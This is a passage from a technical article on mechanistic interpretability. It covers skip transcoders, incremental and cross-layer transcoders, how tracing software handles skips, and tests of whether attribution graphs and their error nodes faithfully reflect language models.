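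The most favourable evidence for skips comes from McDougall and colleagues, whose graphs for one prompt needed fewer feature nodes with a skip than without. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result because the number of feature nodes and the error-node share measure different things. In the invented layer, more of the output traced back to error with the skip, but the features' contribution fell from 0.7 to 0.4, which could easily mean fewer features to read.

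### The effective CLT

Lower reconstruction error was one reason to expect better graphs from skips. Lindsey and colleagues also hoped that a skip would give a PLT the main advantage of a CLT for a fraction of the compute.

When a PLT feature in layer $\ell$ writes its decoder vector $d$ to the residual stream, the skips in later layers read it and write transformed copies. The copy in layer $m$ is

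$$d^{(m)} = S_m\,(I + S_{m-1}) \cdots (I + S_{\ell+1})\,d$$

The feature therefore has an "effective decoder" in every later layer, much as a CLT feature has a learned one.

This would greatly reduce the number of parameters. A GPT-2 CLT with 32,768 features per layer has 78 decoder matrices with about 25 million parameters each, or almost 2 billion in total, while twelve skip matrices have about 7 million in total. Ameisen and colleagues similarly suggested that linear maps shared by all features might capture most of a CLT's benefits.

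Skip PLTs scored below CLTs on both models, which Lindsey and colleagues list as an open puzzle. If cross-layer connections help because MLPs are partly linear and pass information along, a skip connection should be able to provide the same benefit.

### Why the effective CLT falls short

Part of the answer may be that the skip transforms everything in the residual stream. It therefore creates an "effective decoder" for each error vector as well as each feature. A CLT's decoder vectors apply only to feature activations, so they carry nothing from earlier error nodes.

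Another difference is that all features share the skip matrix. Suppose the decoder vector of a Paris feature equals the sum of the decoder vectors for "France" and "capital city". Because the skip is linear, the Paris feature's effective decoder in every later layer must be the sum of the other two features' effective decoders. A CLT could give the Paris feature whatever later outputs it needed. In GPT-2, a skip matrix is determined by what it does to 768 independent vectors, while a PLT in the sweep had 131,072 features per layer.

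The shared maps that Ameisen and colleagues suggest could separate these two explanations. If a map $T_{\ell' \to \ell}$ acts only on what the features in layer $\ell'$ wrote, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} T_{\ell' \to \ell}\, W^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

This design shares its maps between features, as a skip does, but errors can't pass through it. If it scored as well as a CLT, the likely problem with the skip would be the errors it carries. If it scored no better than a skip PLT, the likely problem would be the shared maps.

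Some of the CLT's advantage may also come from shortcuts that a linear map can't implement. In the hand-built network of Lange and colleagues, the second layer outputs 1 only if the two inputs in each of two pairs differ, and early CLT features learned to write that output directly.

A skip can't do this. It would have to output 0 when only the first pair differs, 0 when only the second does, and 1 when both do. A linear map's output when both differ is the sum of its outputs when each differs alone, which is 0. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the output must also be 0 when neither pair differs. So a skip PLT needs a feature in the second layer to reproduce this network exactly, and that feature corresponds to a step the network really takes. To the extent that CLTs score higher because of such shortcuts, a skip PLT's lower score is no disadvantage.

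The same network also shows how a skip term can hide a step. The affine map with the lowest error adds 0.5 for each pair that differs and subtracts 0.25.

| Pairs that differ | True output | Output of the best affine map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

This map explains two thirds of the variance without any features. If the sparsity penalty were strong enough to keep the second layer's feature off, the skip would carry three quarters of the correct answer when both pairs differ. The graph would show two independent contributions that add up, although the network requires both at once. The remaining quarter would be in an error node, the only sign that the graph is missing a step.

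### Incremental CLTs

Incremental CLTs take a different route to a cheaper CLT, by sharing decoder vectors between features. In an ordinary CLT, feature 7 in layer 3 and feature 7 in layer 5 have nothing in common except their number. In the incremental version, every layer has one decoder matrix, and all features with the same number use the same column of it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}} \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

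If feature 7 has an activation of 2 in layer 3, 1 in layer 5, and 0 in every other layer up to layer 6, then layer 6 receives 3 times its own seventh decoder vector. Activations with the same feature index add up across layers, and later layers can only increase the total.

An incremental CLT has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix per layer, the same as PLTs. It needs no more arithmetic than PLTs with the same number of features, because a program can keep a running sum of the activations and multiply it by each layer's decoder matrix once. Training takes more memory because all the layers depend on each other, so the program can't discard one layer's activations before starting the next.

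On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs of similar size, and those with a skip did about as well as full CLTs. With 98,304 features per layer, the incremental CLTs had about three quarters as many parameters as the PLTs and four fifths as many as the full CLTs, so if anything they were at a slight disadvantage.

It isn't clear why a skip would help here when it didn't help PLTs. It may loosen the decoder sharing. In an incremental CLT without a skip, feature 7 from layer 3 and feature 7 from layer 5 have identical effects on the output of layer 6, apart from their strength. But the layer 3 feature has also written to layers 3 and 4, and a skip in layer 6 would transform that extra content, giving the two features different effective decoders. This would require one extra matrix per layer. The researchers were still investigating the result when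 they published it, so it is too early to recommend the design.

They also tried tying the weights the other way round, so that each feature writes the same decoder vector to every later layer. This also uses fewer parameters than a full CLT, but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. It worked properly only after they added learned offsets and scaling factors for each target layer, and even then it was no better than the incremental version.

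### How tracing software treats the skip

A program that builds attribution graphs has to do two things with a skip transcoder. It has to subtract the skip's output when it calculates the error node, and it has to let gradients pass through the skip. Both follow from writing the MLP output as

$$y = W_{\text{skip}}\,x + \text{stop}(y - W_{\text{skip}}\,x)$$

where "stop" tells the program to treat the expression in brackets as a constant. The value is exactly $y$, so the match with the original model isn't affected, but the gradient is $W_{\text{skip}}$ instead of zero.

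Software that does only one of these things, or neither, gives a different score for the same transcoder. The table shows three treatments of the invented layer from earlier.

| Treatment of the skip | Total traced to error | Do the edges account for the target's full input? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from the error, gradients pass through | 0.44 | Yes |
| Left in the error node | 0.64 | Yes |
| Subtracted from the error, gradients blocked | 0.28 | No |

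The third treatment gives the best score but is wrong, because it omits half of the layer's output from the graph and rescales the remaining half, 0.4 from features and 0.1 from error, to 1.

Lindsey and colleagues clearly used the first treatment for their GPT-2 and Llama scores, since they describe the score as including the part of the skip that comes from earlier features. The documentation of the circuit-tracer library is less explicit. The paper by Hanna and colleagues describes stopping gradients at all earlier MLP outputs, which would also block the skip if the code did only that. The only nodes in their graphs are inputs, features, errors and logits.

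The documentation for version 0.5.0 lists the same four. It is credited to Hanna and colleagues but was uploaded from a fork of the project. It describes no skip node or skip setting, although this version supports PLTs for the Gemma 3 models, and those PLTs exist both with and without a skip. *CLT-Forge* builds its graphs with circuit-tracer, so the same uncertainty applies to them.

Users can tell from a single graph which treatment a program uses. They sum all the edges into one feature, add the contribution of the bias terms, and compare the total with the feature's pre-activation in the original model. If the two don't match, the skip's contribution is missing. If they match, the length of the error vectors distinguishes the other two cases, because the squared error is much larger than expected from the transcoder's FVU when the skip is in the error nodes.

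### Making the skip visible

Even when the software is correct, a reader can't tell which edges depend on the skip. The simplest remedy is to calculate the replacement score twice, once with influence passing through the skip and once with the skip's output counted as error. For the invented layer, the share of the output not traced to error would be 0.56 in the first calculation and 0.36 in the second. The difference of 0.20 is the share that researchers can trace to a known source only through the skip's unlabelled matrix.

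Another option is to give the skip its own node in each layer and at each token position. There is a precedent in Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which include attention units (triangles) alongside transcoder features (circles) and let users look up what activates each attention unit. But a skip node would have no such page of examples, because the skip is active on every token.

A single skip node would also create false paths. Suppose the skip carries "Copenhagen" to a Denmark feature and an open quotation mark to a punctuation feature. Because both pass through the same node, the graph would appear to connect the quotation mark to the Denmark feature. The graph would also need as many skip nodes as error nodes.

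Splitting the edges avoids false paths. The researcher runs the backward pass for each target twice, with and without gradients through the skips, and subtracts the second result from the first to get the part of each edge that depends on a skip. In the example with layers 1 and 3, the feature's edge of 3.6 would appear as 2.0 direct and 1.6 through the skip. The second pass doubles the computing time, but the split adds no nodes.

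To see which layer's skip is responsible, a researcher can assign every route to the last skip it passes through. With two layers in between, the edge weight splits into three parts that add up exactly:

$$e^\top (I + S_2)(I + S_1)\,d = \underbrace{e^\top d}_{\text{no skip}} + \underbrace{e^\top S_1 d}_{\text{last skip in layer 1}} + \underbrace{e^\top S_2 (I + S_1)\,d}_{\text{last skip in layer 2}}$$

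Switching off one layer's skip at a time would count the route through both skips twice, so the division would be less clean. Split edges also let us measure $\varepsilon_s$, the share of error in what a skip carries. That would show directly whether the errors carried forward explain the GPT-2 result.

Singular value decomposition goes a step further and divides the matrix itself. It writes the skip as a sum of pairs,

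$$W_{\text{skip}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

in which each pair reads one input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along an output direction $u_i$. The part of an edge that passes through pair $i$ is $\sigma_i\,(e^\top u_i)(v_i^\top d)$ times the source's activation. A researcher could try to label $u_i$ by the tokens it promotes, and $v_i$ by the features whose decoder vectors point the same way.

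The matrix $S_2$ from earlier has only one pair. It reads the first coordinate, with $v = (1, 0)$, and writes along $u = (0.45, 0.89)$ with a strength of 0.89. The error node gained an edge because the error vector $(1, -2)$ has a first coordinate of 1, which the skip transforms in the same way as a feature's contribution.

Real skip matrices would be harder to read. GPT-2 would have up to 768 pairs in each layer, and the approach is practical only if a few of them carry most of the influence. The input directions also have to be at right angles. A model that represents thousands of concepts in 768 dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so each pair would probably mix many concepts. The strengths $\sigma_i$ also don't depend on the prompt, so the strongest pair may do nothing in a particular graph. Ranking pairs by the influence they carry on that prompt would be more useful than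 ranking them by strength.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* suggests another way to study the skip, by comparing it with a separately fitted or derived affine approximation of the MLP. If the two matrices were nearly the same, the skip would mostly represent the MLP's linear behaviour. If they differed a lot, the skip would presumably be compensating for what the features miss, and an edge through it would be weaker evidence about the original model.

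## Testing whether a graph reflects the model

The example graph in *CLT-Forge*, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77, so less than a quarter of the influence on that prediction starts in error nodes. But the score measures the replacement model, and the original model may reach the same answer in another way. A CLT can skip steps that the model takes, and absolute values can make the errors look smaller than they are. Better evidence comes from locating the error, changing features and measuring the effects, running the replacement model without its error nodes, and comparing the transcoder with the model's own neurons.

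### Locating the error by layer and token

Error nodes have a large influence in most graphs, especially for bigger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the circuit-tracer library to generate up to 200 graphs for each of several released transcoders. The median replacement score fell from 0.62 on Gemma 3 1B to 0.49 on Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.60 on Qwen 3 1.7B to 0.40 on Qwen 3 14B.

When half of the influence starts in error nodes, it matters where those nodes are. The influence matrix $B$ already contains the influence of every error node on the logit $t$, so a map of the error costs almost nothing to compute. For token position $p$, it is

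$$E_p = \sum_{\ell} B_{t,\,r(\ell,p)}$$

where $r(\ell,p)$ is the error node at layer $\ell$ and position $p$. Summing over positions instead gives the share for each layer.

Suppose two graphs for a 20-token prompt in a 36-layer model both have an error-node share of 0.35. In the first, the error is spread evenly, so each of the 720 error nodes has an influence of about 0.0005 and a reader can still follow the main paths. In the second, 0.30 of the 0.35 comes from the three tokens of a person's name, so the graph can't show how the model recognised that person.

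Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the scrambled malware request is a real case of the second kind, because error nodes filled the scrambled part of the prompt. A reader can still use it to study how the refusal features led to a refusal, but it can't show whether the model decoded the words or reacted to the strange spelling.

A researcher could distinguish between these two explanations, without labelling anything, by replacing the error vectors on the scrambled tokens with those from an equally scrambled but harmless request. If the refusal features switched off, the original error vectors probably carried the harmful content.

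Some gaps don't show up as error. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but not to anything about 1945, because it doesn't show how attention selected the right option. The researchers found three "correct answer" features by hand, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

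Graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so it may answer a question because those features are off. To find such inactive features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

### Changing features and comparing the effects

If a graph has a path from feature A through feature B to feature C, suppressing A in the original model should weaken B, then C, then the output. Ameisen and colleagues test this with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, give the feature a new activation, and calculate the altered MLP outputs once for the whole range. They then hold those outputs fixed and run the original model from the end of the range, with attention patterns frozen.

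Holding the outputs fixed avoids double counting. Suppose a CLT feature writes 1 unit to layer 2 and 1 unit to layer 3, but in the original model the second unit results from the first. Subtracting 1 in layer 2 already removes both. If a researcher also subtracted 1 in layer 3, layer 3's output would be −1 instead of 0.

Direct edges nearly always pass this test, because the edge from A to B is the linear effect of A's decoder vectors on B, and the intervention changes B through that same effect. The test is informative because it also shows whether C and the output respond.

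For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if both last digits were 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if both last digits were 6. These results support the separation into two paths more strongly than they support any exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

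Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They switched off the features in each graph one at a time and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The influence in the graph and the measured effect had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

This is a good result, but part of it is automatic because the influence between two features includes their direct edge. The calculation also uses absolute values and rankings, so it doesn't test whether an effect had the predicted sign or size.

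A stricter test makes the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compares what happens in later layers. One layer on, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the predicted change is $m$ times as long as the true one, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives an error of

$$1 - 2(0.8)m + m^2$$

which is 0.4 when $m = 1$. The figures would therefore fit a prediction of the right size that points about 37 degrees away from the true change.

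The discrepancies grow over further layers. The direction gets gradually worse, and the size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model's normalisation layers would rescale a large change, while the local replacement model doesn't.

Error nodes are another likely cause, since they stay constant when their inputs change. Even a very small error can matter here. Suppose an MLP computes

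$$y = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$$

and the transcoder predicts $\hat{y} = x$. The error is never larger than 0.1, which is negligible if $x$ ranges from 0 to 10. But the true slope varies between −1 and 3, while the transcoder's slope is always 1. A small increase in $x$ could therefore have three times the predicted effect, or the opposite effect.

Better reconstruction did not make the CLTs respond more like the original model. The largest CLTs for the 18-layer model were slightly less faithful in direction than smaller ones, and their errors in magnitude grew more. PLTs and CLTs had similar cosine similarity scores. The PLTs had lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers.

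These results seem worse than those from the case studies, where interventions usually confirmed the graph. One reason is that the case studies test much coarser predictions. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features and check only whether other groups become stronger or weaker. They also try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect.

Researchers can also adjust the strength of the change. In an acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" group had little effect on the output, so the researchers multiplied its activation by −5, which did affect it. Being able to choose both the range and the strength makes an expected effect fairly easy to find. Applying the same range and strength to unrelated features would show how often such an effect appears by chance.

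Testing features separately can also hide their importance. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 87 transcoder features in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that write to a part of the MLP output used for addition.

| Features removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 most similar to single neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing the 24 less neuron-like features had no effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But removing them together with the other 63 lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 may act as a backup that matters only when the main features are gone, which is why researchers should test groups of features as well as single ones.

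### Running the replacement model without error nodes

The plain replacement model has no error nodes, so comparing its predictions with the original model's shows whether the transcoders alone are sufficient. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. The test is hard to pass because errors compound from layer to layer.

But a lower KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean a better graph. When Lindsey and colleagues finetuned a GPT-2 skip PLT to match the original model's predictions, KL divergence fell, but so did the replacement score.

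Both can happen if later transcoders learn to correct the errors of earlier ones. In this invented example, two layers write directly to a logit, and their original outputs are 10 and 5.

| | Original model | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 output | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Layer 2 output | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Total at the logit | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Error nodes in the graph | – | +2 and 0 | +2 and −2 |
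| Error-node share | – | 2/15 = 13% | 4/19 = 21% |

After finetuning, the replacement model's prediction is perfect because the second mistake cancels the first. In the graph, however, each layer's prediction is compared with that layer's true output, so both mistakes become error nodes, and taking absolute values prevents them from cancelling.

Nobody has shown that this happened in GPT-2. The average FVU hardly changed, so any corrections must have been small or replaced other errors of similar size. A simpler explanation would be that finetuning moved the errors into directions that don't affect the output, though that should have weakened the error nodes' influence and raised the replacement score, unless the skip also carried more error forward.

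Replacing only some of the layers can reveal corrections. If only layer 2 in the example uses its finetuned transcoder, the total is 10 + 7 = 17, which is worse than the result with both layers replaced. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports this kind of test for transcoders that make a base model behave like the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Replacing a subset of layers always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all of them, so the test found no sign of errors that cancel out by the end. The same test on the finetuned GPT-2 transcoders would show whether they depend on such cancellation.

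Training on the final output seems to cause wider problems. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained PLTs and CLTs on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, to compare them with their own method of splitting a model's weights into simple parts. Transcoders trained end to end overfitted to their training objective, so they did worse when the test used a different one.

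The end-to-end transcoders' features were also less coherent. A language model had to find the one text in a group that didn't activate a given feature or part, and it did worse for these transcoders than for the parts found by the new method. Transcoders trained layer by layer scored about as well as those parts. The result comes from one small model, in a paper that promotes a competing method, but it is another reason not to choose transcoders by KL divergence alone.

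### Comparing transcoders with sparsified neurons

A transcoder should explain more than the model's own neurons do with the same number of active units. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Each neuron's activation in these models is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the two signs as separate units, because each responds to a different input direction, and kept only the $k$ strongest units in each layer.

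Pruned neurons did badly at first. On Gemma 3 4B, their FVU was above 1, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. This is probably because Gemma 3 has an extra normalisation layer after the MLP, which changes the scale of the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained several corrections, where $y$ is the pruned MLP output and $x$ is the layer's input:

| Version | Prediction |
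|---|---|
| No correction | $y$ |
| Linear map | $W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$ |
| Linear map and skip | $W_{\text{recon}}\,y + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$ |
| Linear map, skip and rank-1 terms | The same, plus a rank-1 term for each active neuron |

The linear map doesn't make the neurons harder to trace. Multiplying it by a neuron's output vector gives a new output vector, so the map works like a decoder. The skip connection does add an unlabelled path, as it would in a transcoder.

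With the linear map alone, the neurons' KL divergence fell below the transcoders', but their FVU remained higher. Adding the skip lowered the neurons' FVU, and in the comparison across models it was then below the transcoders' too. Adding the rank-1 terms lowered FVU slightly further or left it unchanged. Neither the skip nor the rank-1 terms improved the KL divergence, so the extra accuracy was apparently in parts of the MLP output that hardly affect the prediction.

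The comparison of KL divergence isn't entirely fair, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections partly on KL divergence, which isn't in the usual training loss for transcoders. Finetuning lowered KL divergence by about 40% in GPT-2, so similar finetuning might remove some of the neurons' advantage.

Unlike KL divergence, the replacement score ranks the Gemma Scope transcoders ahead of neurons at low L0. The two results are compatible because the replacement score is computed with the errors added back and measures how much influence they have, whereas KL divergence measures how well the model does without them.

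The pruned neurons also responded to small input changes more like the original MLP than the transcoders did. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, the cosine similarity between the pruned neurons' Jacobian and the MLP's was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than it was for the transcoders.

Neurons also have the advantage of being fixed, while transcoder features depend on the random starting values of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in those values. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 20,400 of the 262,144 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and these made up only a fifth of feature activations. JumpReLU transcoders of the same size had about 67,000 matched features. A node that disappears after retraining could still be a different description of something real, but it is weaker evidence for a specific mechanism.

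There are still good reasons to use transcoders. For 1,500 common word pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the feature or neuron that best detected each pair, then looked at the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the pair 75.6% of the time for Gemma Scope features and almost never for neurons. The neuron comparison is most useful in late layers, where a transcoder that does no better than pruned neurons adds little.

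Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also give some support to the objection that CLTs learn shortcuts. In two open CLTs, features that wrote more strongly to later layers were less similar to any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this preliminary, and a feature that combines several neurons could still be faithful to the model.

### What the error nodes contain

Error nodes could contain concepts the transcoder has no feature for, results the model hasn't finished computing, or mistakes the transcoder introduces. Ameisen and colleagues think missing concepts are part of the explanation, because their CLTs are too small to have a feature for everything the model knows. Adding features lowers the error, but this doesn't show what the remaining error contains.

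Researchers used a grammar task to study the errors of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls", not "assistants". In all but the last two layers, the researchers replaced the autoencoders' errors in the residual stream at the last token with their average over many prompts. They measured performance on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with all the autoencoders' features and errors replaced by their averages.

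Removing the errors lowered performance to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values then raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, while restoring features in layers 16 and 17 had little effect. Removing the errors in layers 11 to 18 lowered performance more than removing them in any other block of eight layers.

So most of the errors' effect on the verb seems to pass through a small group of later features. The errors may contain early steps in computing those features, spread over several layers in a form that no single autoencoder can represent. But they could also contain finished features that the autoencoders missed. Restoring the later features can't distinguish these explanations, because it supplies those features however the model normally computes them.

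The errors must carry some information about the subject, because inserting errors from a prompt with the opposite grammatical number also shifted the prediction towards the wrong verb. Keeping the activations within their normal range therefore can't be their only effect.

Only part of this carries over to transcoders. An autoencoder on the residual stream is trained to reconstruct everything that earlier layers wrote, so a concept it misses can appear in the errors of many consecutive layers. A transcoder's error is only the missing part of one MLP output. In the Gemma study, removing the errors from MLP and attention outputs did much less damage than removing those from the residual stream. Transcoders can also make a kind of mistake that autoencoders can't, because they have to imitate a computation as well as represent its result.

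The method would work for transcoders. A researcher could remove the error nodes from a few layers, see which later features change, and restore those features one group at a time. If restoring a few features brought back the prediction, the graph could at least show what the unexplained influence was for. Comparing PLTs with CLTs would also help. A CLT feature can write to several layers, so a CLT should capture more of the errors if they mainly contain partial results spread over layers.

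### What a published graph should report

The evidence a graph needs depends on the claims made from it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature being present in the model's activations to a feature explaining the model's computation. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour. High replacement and completeness scores alone can't support those claims.

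A reader could judge a graph much better if it came with the following information:

- **Prompt selection.** How many prompts the researchers tried, how they chose this one, and how many graphs they couldn't interpret.
- **Transcoder.** Its type, number of features, activation function and whole-model L0, and whether it has a skip term.
- **Scores.** The replacement and completeness scores before and after pruning, with the pruning thresholds. For a skip transcoder, the replacement score should also appear with the skip's output counted as error.
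- **Location of the error.** The error-node share for each layer and token, especially next to the step that the researchers claim to explain.
- **Interventions.** The features changed, the strength and layer range, and whether attention was frozen. The results should include every setting tried and the same changes to unrelated features.
- **Predicted and measured effects.** The sign and size of each effect, with direct edges separate from knock-on effects.
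- **Prediction without error nodes.** The replacement model's most likely next token and its KL divergence from the original on this prompt.
- **Neuron baseline.** The replacement score of pruned neurons on the same prompt at the same L0.

Most of these figures come from calculations researchers already run to make the graph. The interventions take the most work, so it makes sense to start with the step the explanation depends on most. For the Dallas prompt, that would mean suppressing the Texas features and checking whether the model still answers "Austin".
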